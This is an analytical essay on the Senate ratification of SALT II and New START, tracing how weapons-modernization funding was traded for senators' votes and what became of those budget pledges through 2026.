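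Nunn had reason to want specific budget figures. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a supporter of SALT I complains that every weapons program promised in 1972 had since been "either canceled, delayed, or stretched out." The complaint was too harsh about Trident, whose first submarine had been launched by December 1979, but it was true of the B-1.

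The administration had weakened its own offer. In making its case for the treaty that spring, it argued that all the planned defense increases "would still be needed without it," according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. If so, a senator could vote against SALT II and still expect the money. In a December speech, Carter tried to repair this by warning that, without the treaty, nuclear weapons would take a larger share of whatever the country spent on defense.

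Carter's team expected SALT II to make Congress more willing to modernize nuclear forces, according to *The Nitze Scenario*. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator who opposed the treaty, thought a modest treaty would make Congress less willing. His argument was dangerous for Carter because it gave hawks reason to think the treaty itself would undo the side payment.

### Objections from the left

Every concession to Nunn risked losing the votes of senators who opposed an arms buildup. In March 1979 George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire wrote to urge Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons the treaty did not cover.

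McGovern, a South Dakota Democrat, complained that by the time SALT II expired, the United States and the Soviet Union would have more than tripled their nuclear warheads since the talks began. He said he would vote for the treaty only if it came with a clear plan for cuts in the next one, SALT III.

McGovern had unusual leverage in the Foreign Relations Committee because the administration needed his vote to defeat any amendment that would reopen negotiations. It had lined up 8 of the 15 members, including him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979).

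On 1 November the committee unanimously accepted a declaration by McGovern and John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican. It urged the president to seek yearly reductions in SALT II's ceilings, with a special effort to cut land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It also stated the Senate's conviction that it should not consent to a SALT III treaty that failed to comply with the declaration.

McGovern copied Jackson's approach. He had concluded from Cranston's 1972 amendment that merely calling for reductions achieved nothing, so he added a method and a threat. The Federation conceded that the threat could not bind a future Senate. But the threat gave Carter a vote without increasing the budget or requiring anything new of Moscow.

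### From the Cuba brigade to Afghanistan

In August a dispute inside the government over a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The troops had been there since the missile crisis of 1962, and officials disagreed about whether they were meant for combat. The brigade had no bearing on missile limits, but if American intelligence had overlooked troops so close to Florida, senators could reasonably ask whether it would detect treaty violations in Siberia. The Foreign Relations hearings lost weeks to the subject.

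The committee began considering amendments on 15 October, with Rowny at the witness table advising the minority. Iranian militants took Americans hostage in Tehran at the start of November, and the committee finished its work that month. None of the amendments that would have required Soviet agreement passed. When asked, Richard Lugar, then Baker's campaign manager, would not commit to supporting the treaty even if the committee adopted his amendment.

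The Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II 9 to 6. That 60 percent majority fell short of the two-thirds Carter needed on the floor, and the committee was friendlier to the treaty than the Armed Services Committee. In December, an Armed Services Committee report written by Jackson condemned the treaty as "unequal" and "unbalanced," according to *Letter to Ronald Reagan from James A. McClure, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms*. Nunn voted against releasing the report, and observers thought he was leaning toward the treaty.

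The letter of 17 December was more worrying because its signers were senators Carter still hoped to win over. They praised the new defense program but complained of "the ongoing slippage in America's comparative military position." The signers, listed with Carter's reply in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979), were eight Democrats, including Nunn, and eleven Republicans, including John Warner and Alan Simpson. Carter answered that he was confident of finding "common ground" and offered to begin meetings soon.

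His reply shows that the bargaining was no longer only about the defense budget. The senators had also raised the treaty's terms and Soviet conduct. Carter could ask Congress for more defense spending, but he needed Brezhnev's agreement to change the treaty and could not control what the Soviet army did.

It invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader to delay consideration of the treaty.

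### Whether SALT II could have passed

Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who wrote a history of the ratification fight, thinks the Senate would have consented to SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August 1979, though many accounts treat the treaty as doomed from early on. Kreps and colleagues use his judgment to argue that even a dovish president can win consent by offering enough in return, as their model predicts.

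Some contemporary evidence supports Caldwell. One conservative opponent told the Washington Post, "I smell ratification." Even in December, after the Cuban dispute and the hostage crisis, the Federation of American Scientists forecast that the treaty would "likely pass, if slightly changed." It expected the administration to find about 53 votes to defeat amendments, then win the remaining votes by accepting a few changes that Moscow could accept. The Federation wanted arms control, so it may have been too optimistic, but it had watched the committee closely.

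August is a poor choice, however. Carter had rejected Nunn's figure on 27 July and did not concede even part of it until October, so an August vote would have come before the bargain that was supposed to win it. Baker and Jackson were already opposed. The committee had not begun considering amendments, and the Senate had nothing to vote on without its report. Caldwell may be right about the mood of the Senate, but nobody has identified 67 senators who would have voted for the treaty.

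By mid-December, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, SALT II was probably more likely to fail than to pass, but the outcome was still open. Nineteen senators had signed a letter asking for meetings about the treaty, which suggests they had not decided to reject it. If Cranston's 50 supporters had held firm and none of them had signed the letter, Carter would have needed 17 of the 19 signers to reach the required 67 votes. That would have been very hard, and he would have been asking the Republicans among them to help a Democratic president in an election year.

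Carter's best chance to win consent to SALT II may have come in 1977. If he had finished the treaty Ford left him, he might have brought it to the Senate before the revolution in Iran, the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba and Baker's campaign. This would have taken some months at least, because the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles were still in dispute. Instead, he spent over two years negotiating a treaty much like the one he had started with.

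### What happened to the money and the limits

In the model, the treaty and the side payment either both take effect or neither does. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, SALT II stalled while support for military spending grew, and hawks got far more than Nunn had asked for without having to vote for the treaty. Defense spending rose 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, according to Woolf, and Reagan revived the B-1 and put the MX missile, which Carter had approved, into production.

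For a while, Carter and Reagan both generally kept to SALT II's limits, even though the Senate had never approved the treaty. Reagan had campaigned against it as "fatally flawed" and called it "illegal... because we're not equal in this Treaty," according to McClure and colleagues. He was presumably referring to the Jackson amendment, a request to the president that hawks had come to see as legally binding.

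On 28 November 1986 the United States exceeded one of SALT II's ceilings when it put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles. Reagan blamed Soviet violations. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, he said that the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 5,000 to more than 9,000 since the treaty was signed, and that the Soviets would not necessarily build much more without it.

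Fifty-seven senators, ten of them Republicans, signed a letter urging President Reagan to return to the SALT II limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II*. They warned that the breach was an "open invitation to the Soviets" to do the same. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had consented to it.

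## New START in the lame-duck Senate of 2010

Like Carter, Obama tried to win a hawkish senator's support for a treaty by promising more money for weapons. The senator, Jon Kyl, bargained with the administration for more than a year and then voted no. New START passed anyway because enough other Republicans accepted the terms Obama had offered Kyl.

The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to *The New START Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service report (Woolf, 2011).

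Obama's side had 58 senators after Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, took over a Democratic seat in November 2010. If all 100 senators voted, it needed at least nine Republican votes. Kyl, the second-ranking Republican, had led the campaign against the test ban in 1999, and his colleagues let him negotiate for them. "When he talks, we listen," said Lamar Alexander of Tennessee. Kreps and colleagues report at least thirty exchanges between Kyl and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010.

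### The $80 billion plan

Congress linked the treaty to weapons spending before negotiations ended. Section 1251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2010 required that a report on modernizing the nuclear arsenal accompany the treaty. In March 2010 the arms control campaigner John Isaacs predicted that Republicans would also seek conditions on missile defense and weapons spending (Isaacs (2010), in *START follow-on*).

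Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May with a ten-year, $80 billion plan for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains warheads and runs the weapons plants. This was the agency's whole weapons budget for the decade, and only part of it was new. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* puts the increase at $10 billion. The increase was about $16 billion compared with ten years at the 2010 level of $6.4 billion a year. Obama agreed that the weapons complex needed modernizing but said the plan went beyond what he would have preferred.

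Republican opposition during the hearings led John Kerry, the Foreign Relations chairman, to postpone the committee's vote. He then replaced his own draft resolution of ratification with one by Richard Lugar, the senior Republican, which the Hoover Institution said dealt with missile defense "extensively." The committee approved it 14 to 4 on 16 September. Republicans Lugar, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia voted yes, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Analysis of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee passage of the New START* (2010).

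Congress began making side payments for New START before the full Senate voted. That autumn, it held most agencies to the previous year's spending but gave the nuclear weapons agency $624 million more, according to Foreign Policy in Focus (2010).

### Kyl's refusal

The November elections made the treaty harder to ratify after January, when Obama would need 14 Republican votes instead of nine. Until then, the old Senate would meet in a "lame-duck" session, in which defeated and retiring members could still vote.

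The administration sent General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, and Jim Miller, a senior civilian official, to see Kyl. They offered another $4.1 billion for 2012 to 2016 in exchange for his vote, and the offer would expire with the session. Darling (2010) retells this account from Time in *Playing Politics on National Security on New START Treaty*. On 16 November Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. A senior official later called it "one of the lowest moments of our time in government."

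If Obama had waited for the new Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee would have had to approve the treaty again, and its new members could have asked for more hearings. The administration and its allies expected a delay of at least six to twelve months. The day after Kyl's announcement, administration officials decided to look for the votes without him.

They also kept the funding offer open. The updated section 1251 plan, dated that same day, raised the ten-year total to more than $85 billion. (*Obama Scores Win with New START Ratification* (Global Issues, 2010) mistakenly gives this as a five-year figure.) The annual budget would rise from $7 billion in 2011 to between $9.4 billion and $9.8 billion in 2020. About $1 billion of the total was for the growing cost of contractors' pensions.

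Time magazine had described a private offer for Kyl's vote. After Kyl refused, the administration published the larger budget, which gave every other Republican a concession to cite. Kyl and Corker helped by stating their condition publicly on 24 November, when they wrote that they could not support nuclear cuts without "adequate attention" to modernization.

### The senators who replaced Kyl

Kreps and colleagues identify Corker as the main substitute. Corker, whom Kerry called a "straight dealer," was more conservative than the pivotal senator and had already voted for the treaty in committee.

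Alexander, the third-ranking Republican, enlisted three fellow members of the Appropriations Committee, Daniel Inouye, Dianne Feinstein and Thad Cochran. On 16 December the four wrote to Obama that they would vote for the treaty and for the weapons funds if he requested them. They also asked him to exempt the funds from any future limit on non-defense spending, which could have applied because the nuclear weapons agency was part of the Energy Department.

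Obama answered on 20 December that he would pursue the program "for as long as I am President" and would treat its budget like defense spending. Both letters appear in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010). This was a firmer bargain than Carter's with Nunn, because the senators who wrote the spending bills had also committed in writing. The bargain still depended on Obama and his allies staying in power.

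In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record (2010), the directors of the weapons laboratories again stressed that the program would need "sustained attention and continued refinement." Similar warnings in 1999 had given senators a reason to reject the test ban. This time a senator quoted the directors to support an amendment that would add a condition on modernization funding.

Obama also had the backing of Republicans outside the Senate. On 2 December five former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, James Baker, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell, endorsed the treaty in the Washington Post. Lugar told the Senate on 15 December that every former or serving secretary of state or defense who had taken a public position supported it, including ten Republicans and five Democrats (Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010)). New START's opponents had nobody comparable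 to the six former defense secretaries whom opponents of the test ban could cite in 1999.

Brian Darling of the Heritage Foundation dismissed the military's support, arguing that officers would naturally back a treaty their commander in chief had signed. Two days later, the former secretaries pointed out in their own article that a Republican president had first appointed the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Missile Defense Agency.

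### Missile defense and the amendments

On 18 December Obama told Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, in a letter that New START did not limit American missile defenses and that he planned to deploy all four phases of a system in Europe. He left himself room to change the later phases if technology or the threat changed. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, told the Senate that the interceptor for the fourth phase was not yet under development and could not be ready before 2020, when Obama would be out of office.

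The Senate had taken up the treaty on 15 December by 66 votes to 32, with nine Republicans in favor. The motion needed only a majority, but the tally showed that two-thirds was within reach. Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, had threatened to have the whole treaty read aloud to use up time, but the Republican leaders dropped the idea.

Amendments that required something of Russia failed. Besides the two attempts to change the preamble, the Senate rejected a demand for a binding Russian promise on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles by 31 to 62 (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 296*). It also rejected a demand about telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights, by 30 to 63 (ProPublica).

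All four conditions that the Senate added before the final vote came from Republicans who then voted against the treaty. Kyl wrote two of them, McCain led the one on missile defense, and George LeMieux of Florida led the one on tactical weapons. Some observers had expected McCain to vote yes if his amendment passed and to bring three or four colleagues with him.

These amendments required Obama to give up little. Kerry said McCain's amendment put into the resolution "what the President is doing anyway." Corker, who cosponsored it, said the treaty could have been called the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010," and he voted yes (Congressional Record). Kirk wanted to go further and send Russia the text of Obama's letter as a formal understanding, but Kerry objected that Kirk had filed the proposal too late.

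### The 13 Republicans and the margin

Alexander announced his support on the morning of 21 December. Corker, Isakson, Lisa Murkowski, George Voinovich and Robert Bennett soon followed. "We know when we've been beaten," Orrin Hatch of Utah told reporters, according to MPR News' *Obama secures GOP votes for US-Russia nuclear pact* (2010). Eleven Republicans voted for cloture that day. Judd Gregg, who had missed the cloture vote, and Mike Johanns joined them in voting for the treaty on the final vote.

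According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*, the 2019 article on the treaty and Senate elections, New START passed "by just four votes." That figure would be right if all 100 senators had voted, but three were absent, so the treaty had six votes to spare. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* gives a margin of seven, the number of supporters who would have had to switch to defeat the treaty. The absences also reduced the number of Republican votes Obama needed from nine to seven, and he got 13.

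The four-vote figure would be right if the three absentees had voted no, and they probably would have. Kyl announced that Jim Bunning of Kentucky would have voted no. Bunning and the other two, Kit Bond and Sam Brownback, had all signed a Republican letter against moving ahead. The list of signers published by the Council for a Livable World also included Johanns.

| Next election | Yes | No | Absent | Republicans who voted yes |
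|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (leaving in January 2011) | 3 | 1 | 3 | Bennett (Utah), Gregg (New Hampshire), Voinovich (Ohio) |
| 2012 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Brown (Massachusetts), Corker (Tennessee), Lugar (Indiana), Snowe (Maine) |
| 2014 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Alexander (Tennessee), Cochran (Mississippi), Collins (Maine), Johanns (Nebraska) |
| 2016 | 2 | 10 | 0 | Isakson (Georgia), Murkowski (Alaska) |

Senators who explained their votes gave different reasons. Cochran, of Mississippi, said the president's letter had eased his worry that Obama's commitment to modernization might not last (Congressional Record). Susan Collins of Maine cared more about Russia's tactical weapons, and she announced her support after the secretaries of state and defense assured her in writing that the administration was committed to reducing them, The Moscow Times (2010) reported. Lugar wanted American inspectors back in Russia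 and feared that a rejection would cost Russian help against Iran and North Korea. Alexander said 1,550 warheads were enough "to blow any attacker to kingdom come," and he also cited the $85 billion, the inspections, the military's views on missile defense, and the Republican secretaries of state.

### Payment, elections or inspections

The change in the Senate's membership best explains why Obama insisted on a vote in December. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked why the Senate could not wait five more weeks. By then, the number of Republicans Obama needed would have risen by more than half. *Brakeman or booster?*, which compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021, supports Obama's concern about the new Senate. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty skeptics in the Senate was one factor in the decline of arms control after the Cold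 War.

Inspections were another reason to hurry, because American inspectors had been absent from Russia since December 2009 and the Pentagon knew less about Russian forces with each month of delay. This probably mattered a good deal to Lugar and the former officials. But the former secretaries of state, who put inspections first among their reasons, declined to recommend when the Senate should vote. The 26 Republicans who voted no also knew about the lapse in inspections, so it can't explain by itself why 13 voted yes.

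*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* gives more weight to the timing, because it gave moderate Republicans political cover. The retiring senators fit this explanation well, since three of the four who voted supported the treaty. Murkowski may fit too, because she had lost her party's primary that year and won re-election without its nomination.

The votes of the other Republicans fit this pattern less well. Those who had just won election had the most political cover because they would not face voters again until 2016, yet only two of the 12 voted yes, compared with four of the ten whose seats were up in 2012. Ideology could account for some of this difference, since several of the newly re-elected senators were among the most conservative. Fear of primary challenges may also have reduced support for the treaty. The Stimson Center thought Graham, who had seemed open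 to a deal, was preparing for a challenge from the right.

The article may still be right about the party as a whole. Approving the treaty before November would have given Obama a victory during the campaign, and Republican leaders would have fought harder to prevent it. The Senate did not vote then, so there is no earlier vote to compare with the lame-duck one.

The evidence for payment is more direct, because Alexander, Cochran and Corker all cited the weapons money as a reason for their support. If those three had voted no, the treaty would still have passed, 68 to 29. It would have failed by one vote, 64 to 33, if the four Republicans who declared their support after Alexander on 21 December had also voted no. The money therefore decided the outcome only if these three senators influenced others, as Kreps and colleagues' model predicts.

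Some of those four may not have needed persuading. Isakson had voted yes in committee, and Bennett had said he was "generally disposed" to support the treaty before Obama answered the appropriators. But Isakson's committee vote came after the $80 billion pledge in May, so even he may have wanted the money. That pledge probably did more for the treaty than the $4.1 billion that officials added in November to win over Kyl.

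Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* offers a simpler explanation, that 13 Republicans found the security arguments compelling. That could be true even if side payments also mattered. A senator who doubted that aging warheads would work could reasonably think a smaller arsenal was safe only if the government spent more on it. Kyl said in January 2011 that modernization and missile defense were "closely tied" to the Senate's support (Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2011)), though he was then pressing Congress for the money and so had a strong reason to say this.

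### Critics on the right and the left

Darling accused Obama of trying to buy Kyl's vote and compared the offer to the "Cornhusker Kickback," the extra health care money for Nebraska that helped win Senator Ben Nelson's vote for Obama's health reform. He argued that weapons money did nothing to fix the treaty's flaws and that the administration was refusing to release the negotiating record, which might show a secret deal on missile defense. In *On Arms Control, Learn from Reagan*, Holmes and Perle (2010) denied that partisanship drove the skeptics and argued that the treaty would hamper missile defenses and waste American bargaining power.

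The comparison with Nebraska is partly unfair. Nelson's concession benefited one state, whereas the weapons budget paid for a national program that affected whether the cuts were safe. Alexander argued that a country with fewer warheads could not risk having "a collection of wet matches." But he and Corker also had a local interest, because one of the plan's two new buildings, the Uranium Processing Facility, was to be built at Oak Ridge in their state. Both men therefore had a reason to support the package even if they had doubts about Russia, which makes their endorsements weaker evidence that the treaty was safe.

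Darling's point about the treaty's flaws is stronger. Obama's funding for laboratories gave a senator who believed that New START restricted missile defense no reason to change his mind. Obama's letter and the missile defense condition addressed that objection but did not change the treaty's text.

Critics on the left thought the money promised to win ratification had defeated the treaty's purpose. Darwin BondGraham of the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes new weapons plants, called New START an "arms affirmation treaty" in Foreign Policy in Focus. Because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, he calculated that the United States could comply by removing as few as 162 of its 1,968 deployed warheads, about 8 percent. In return, he argued, the weapons complex got money that Congress might otherwise have cut, without a proper debate about whether the country needed it. He also blamed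 peace groups, saying their eagerness for ratification encouraged Republicans to ask for more.

He suspected military contractors of shaping the deal. Over five years, companies with an interest in the weapons programs had given members of the Foreign Relations Committee more than $765,000, including about $424,000 to Democrats. This is weak evidence that the money influenced the treaty vote, since the Democrats would have voted yes anyway. It may better explain why so few of them objected to the spending.

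The way the administration promoted its nuclear weapons budgets supports BondGraham's argument about the money. The Ploughshares Fund's *The Obama Administration's Unprecedented Commitment to Modernization* reports that the head of the nuclear weapons agency said his predecessor, who had served under George W. Bush, "would have killed" for such budgets. But BondGraham's account of the treaty leaves out inspections, which would give the United States information about Russian forces even if neither side removed many warheads.

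## What became of the nuclear modernization pledges

The Senate voted on New START once, in December 2010. Obama's side of the bargain, a ten-year plan to spend more than $85 billion on the weapons complex, depended on future votes in Congress. A president can only request money. Both houses must appropriate it every year, and the House had played no part in the bargain.

Once the treaty was in force, Obama could therefore ask for less than he had promised, or Congress could refuse to provide what he asked for. By the spring of 2012, both had happened.

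The administration and the Senate had also described the ten-year figures differently. In the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), officials wrote that their projections were not "fixed in stone" and that they would adjust them every year. A month later, the Senate called the same figures a minimum in Condition 9 of its resolution.

### Ten years of budgets

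The table compares the plan for Weapons Activities, the account that pays for warheads, laboratories and plants, with the budgets that followed. Figures are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | 2010 plan | Requested | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.87 |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.21 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.58 | 7.58 a year, until March 2013 |
| 2016 | 8.9 | 8.85 | about 8.85 |
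| 2017 | 8.9–9.0 | 9.24 | 9.32 |
| 2018 | 9.2–9.3 | 10.24 | 10.64 |
| 2019 | 9.4–9.6 | 11.02 | 11.10 |
| 2020 | 9.4–9.8 | 12.41 | 12.46 |

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *FY2013 NNSA Budget Tabulation For Selected Items* gives the appropriations for 2011 and 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2020) gives those for 2017 onward. The 2016 appropriation is calculated from the increase given in the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Requests Increase in Nuclear Weapons Budget*.

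For 2014, Obama requested about $7.9 billion, less than the planned $8.4 billion. For 2015, Congress provided $8.0 billion, less than the planned $8.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, the service's figure excludes counterterrorism programs that officials wanted to move to another account.

If Congress appropriated roughly as much in 2013 and 2014 as in 2012, the total for the decade was about $89 billion, slightly more than planned. Senators who voted for the treaty to secure the planned ten-year total would then have got it. But funding fell short of the plan while Obama was making the requests. Trump had made those senators no promises, yet almost all the funding above the planned amounts came under him, in 2018 to 2020.

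### House cuts and the Los Alamos building

On 11 February 2011, six days after New START took effect, Hal Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a bill that gave weapons activities $312 million less than Obama had requested. Congress restored some of the money. House Republicans then cut almost $600 million from the 2012 request, according to *Fact Sheet* (Reif 2013), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty. The final cut for 2012 was $416 million.

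House Republicans led the first cuts to the money that Senate Republicans had bargained for. Rogers had not promised to protect it.

In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which held down the growth of defense spending and threatened deeper automatic cuts. Obama's 2013 request was about 4 percent below the plan, a gap that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) heard was "reasonable" because the plan was nine months older than the act. In September 2012 a stopgap law held most energy and water programs close to their 2012 levels but gave weapons activities the full 2013 request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. The pledge did not guarantee an amount, but it may have helped give weapons work priority when money was scarce.

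The 2013 request also dropped construction money for the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement facility, a new plutonium building at Los Alamos, and put off the work for at least five years. The Arms Control Association reported that the delay would save $1.8 billion through 2017. Officials chose to speed up the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee instead, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Weapons Program Gets Boost in FY13*. Reif blames the delay on rising costs at the Tennessee plant and in the B61 bomb refurbishment, and notes that the appropriations committees of both houses accepted it.

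Obama had certified, under Condition 13, that he intended to speed up the design of both buildings and to request full funding for them once the designs were complete. Officials had not expected to finish 90 percent of the design work until fiscal 2013, so the promise to request full funding had not yet come due. The promise to speed up the design is harder to reconcile with a five-year delay, but Condition 13 required the president only to certify what he intended when he signed and did not bar him from changing his plans later.

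The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Bait and Switch on Nuclear Modernization Must Stop* complained that the promises had "not survived the first year" of the treaty. It accepted that the total funding showed some commitment but objected to how the administration was spending it. The criticism was fair for the plutonium building, which senators had named in the resolution.

### The one report under Condition 9

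Congress underfunded the plan for 2012, which triggered the report required by Condition 9. Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta sent it on 5 June 2012, almost four months late. It was a page and a half long, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Panetta and Chu* (2012).

The secretaries wrote that the shortfall had not harmed the arsenal, that they wanted no money beyond the 2013 request, and that staying in New START was still in the national interest. That satisfied the condition, which required an explanation and carried no penalty. Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, who had voted for the treaty, asked for a Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the budget.

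House Republicans went further in their version of the 2013 defense bill, which would have delayed or blocked American reductions under the treaty until the modernization plan received full funding. They did not get their way, and I doubt the threat could have worked. Carrying it out would have endangered the inspections in Russia that many senators had voted for, over a weapons budget that was rising by 5 percent.

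Condition 9 also applied if the work needed more money than the plan estimated. Its terms therefore required the same report for the larger budgets from 2017 on as for the smaller ones before them.

### The programs in 2026

The 2010 plan also included about $100 billion over ten years for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads. Those programs were at very different stages.

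| Program | Plan in November 2010 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine (Columbia) | First patrol in 2029; $29.4 billion through 2020 | The Pentagon delayed it by two years in 2012; shipyards are building the first boat |
| Bomber (B-21) | A study of which type to build; $1.7 billion through 2015 | First flew in 2023 |
| Land-based missile (Sentinel) | No decision to replace the Minuteman III, which would serve through 2030 | At least $141 billion; first missiles ready in the early 2030s |
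| Long-range cruise missile | Production from about 2025 | Still in development in 2020, with a refurbished W80 warhead |
| Uranium Processing Facility | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion; usable by 2020 | Still under construction |
| Los Alamos plutonium building | $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion; usable by 2020 | Put off in 2012 |

Sentinel's cost has grown the most. The Pentagon first expected the program to cost $77.7 billion. In January 2024, with the projected cost at about $160 billion, it declared a breach of the Nunn-McCurdy law, which forces a review when a weapon's cost rises too far. Six months later it decided to keep the missile and restructure the program, at an estimated $140.9 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Silos and launch centers, spread over thousands of miles of the Great Plains, accounted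 for most of the increase. Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* reports that the Air Force now plans to dig new silos instead of reusing the old ones.

In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that Sentinel's first test flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) describes the office's warning that the Minuteman III might have to serve until 2050. The Air Force was still working on new cost figures in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, so the July 2024 estimate remains the latest official one.

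The warhead budget also now far exceeds the 2010 plan. Congress appropriated $20.4 billion for weapons activities in 2026, and a separate budget law added $3.9 billion, most of it for use the same year. The request for 2027 is $27.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). House appropriators have again proposed less than the president wants, $22.1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Summary FY27*.

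### How much of this the treaty caused

In January 2010, three months before Obama signed New START, Vice President Biden announced that the next budget would raise funding for weapons activities by $600 million, with more than $5 billion extra over five years. The Navy had already begun research on the new submarine. The Pentagon had decided to build a bomber and was studying what kind.

Biden's announcement is imperfect evidence of what Obama would have done without a treaty, because the bargaining with Jon Kyl had already begun. The $4.1 billion that the administration added in November 2010 is the funding most likely to have resulted from the treaty. Officials gave technical reasons for the increase, such as higher costs for the two buildings as their designs advanced. Those reasons may all have been true, but they do not explain the timing.

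Darwin BondGraham complained in Foreign Policy in Focus that the ratification debate protected the weapons budget. The stopgap law of 2012 supports his complaint, but the House cuts of 2011 show that the protection was weak.

The treaty explains much less of the growth since 2017. The Congressional Research Service attributes that growth to policy decisions and expanding programs. It also cites press reports that much of the 25 percent increase requested for 2021 would cover undisclosed cost overruns. Sentinel also resulted more from later decisions than from the treaty. Condition 11 required Obama to certify that he intended to "modernize or replace" the land-based missile, and refurbishing the Minuteman III would have met that requirement.

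### The treaty expires and the spending continues

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Biden had used in 2021. The Senate has not voted on a successor, so no treaty now limits how many long-range warheads the United States and Russia deploy.

Congress is considering a larger weapons program. Current law calls for producing 80 plutonium cores a year as close to 2030 as possible, and the House Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would require at least 180 a year by 2050. One of the two committee versions of the 2027 defense bill would also authorize up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

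Senators who cared mainly about weapons therefore did better over the long run than those who cared mainly about limits, because a submarine or missile can serve for decades, while New START could last fifteen years at most. But senators who wanted limits also gained from the bargain. The treaty lasted fifteen years, five more than Obama's modernization plan covered, and American inspectors visited Russian bases for about nine of those fifteen years.

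### Whether spending brings better treaties

Many supporters of modernization argue that weapons spending helps arms control because a rival makes concessions when it fears what the United States is building. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, warned in May 2020 that cutting these programs during negotiations would hand the initiative to Moscow or Beijing. If he was right, a president who funds weapons to win over senators also improves his position abroad.

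Woolf tested the argument that year on four treaties. Her first objection was that people start from a successful negotiation and look backward for the spending they assume caused it.

Nixon's officials defended the Safeguard missile defense system as a bargaining chip for the ABM Treaty. But Safeguard had barely survived in the Senate, so Soviet leaders could guess that it had little bargaining value. They may also have wanted limits because they doubted that their own defenses would work or that they could afford them. No one can know how the talks would have gone without Safeguard, and Woolf does not claim to have ruled out its influence.

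The INF Treaty is the best case for the view that new weapons can help bring about arms control. NATO put new American missiles in Europe from 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union accepted the total ban that Reagan had proposed in 1981. Woolf points out that Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived and returned only in 1985, the year Gorbachev took power, and she gives him much of the credit. This shows that the missiles were not enough on their own, but they may still have been necessary. NATO governments had doubted from the start that Moscow would trade away its own missiles without facing a similar threat.

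Her argument is stronger on START. The talks made no progress while Reagan's budgets were rising, and sped up only after the increases stopped. New American weapons may have slowed the last years of negotiation, because the two sides had to agree on limits and counting rules for each one. Reagan called the MX missile a bargaining chip, but START did not restrain it.

With START II, the United States did negotiate from strength. Russia could not afford its arsenal and agreed to give up its largest missile, the SS-18, a concession Washington had wanted for twenty years. In return, the United States would scrap the MX, in which the Pentagon had lost interest. But the American advantage came largely from the Soviet collapse, and it did not last. In 2002, after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia withdrew from START II, which had never been implemented, and kept its SS-18s.

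Events since Woolf's review also give little support to Billingslea's view. Annual appropriations for warheads and plants rose from $12.5 billion in 2020 to $20.4 billion in 2026 without leading to a new treaty with Russia, though the war in Ukraine would probably have prevented one at any level of spending.

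## Campaigns by industry, veterans and civic groups

A president who promises money for weapons has to get it from Congress. Companies, veterans' organizations and churches can help him win votes without such a promise, because they can give senators things he can't.

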